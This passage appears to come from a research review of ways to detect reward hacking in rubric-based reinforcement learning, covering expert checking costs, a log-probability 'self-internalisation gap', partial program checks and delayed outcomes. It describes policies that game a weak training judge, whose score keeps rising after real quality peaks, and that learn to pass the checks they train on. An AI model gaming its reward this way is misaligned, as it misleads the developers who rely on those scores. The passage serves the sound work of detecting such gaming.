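Most of the held-out judges in these studies were much stronger than the policies they assessed, but a developer training the best available model has no such judge. Goel and colleagues note that human experts would then have to do the checking that Claude 4 Sonnet did in their study. They allowed their experts 45 minutes per comparison. At that rate, 200 comparisons would take 150 hours for one checkpoint. Dorner and colleagues showed that a judge no better than the policy can at most halve the number of human labels needed to measure the policy's accuracy. An equally strong model from another company may have different biases, so it can still help the developer decide when to ask the experts.

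*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a signal that needs no second judge. At each checkpoint, the policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then calculate how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric:

self-internalisation gap = average of [ log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, rubric) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer written with the rubric, and π is the current policy's probability, with each logarithm averaged over the words or word fragments in the answer. The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write as though it had been given the rubric. With a weak training judge, the gap stopped improving partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where a panel of three strong models gave its highest score. The training judge's score kept rising almost to the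 end. But the panel used the same rubric, so the gap may miss faults that the rubric doesn't mention. The researchers tested the gap only on models with up to 32 billion parameters.

Partial rule-based checks don't require a stronger model. The Qwen Team used a program to check a subset of its model's predictions and gave those checks a tenth of the weight in the reward. A program could compare an essay's quotations with their sources, though the essay could pass and still make a shallow argument. A developer should keep some of these checks out of the reward, because the policy will learn to pass the ones it trains on.

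Delayed outcomes, such as the results of a pilot study, arrive too late to stop a training run, but they can show how much weight to give the experts' preferences in the next one.
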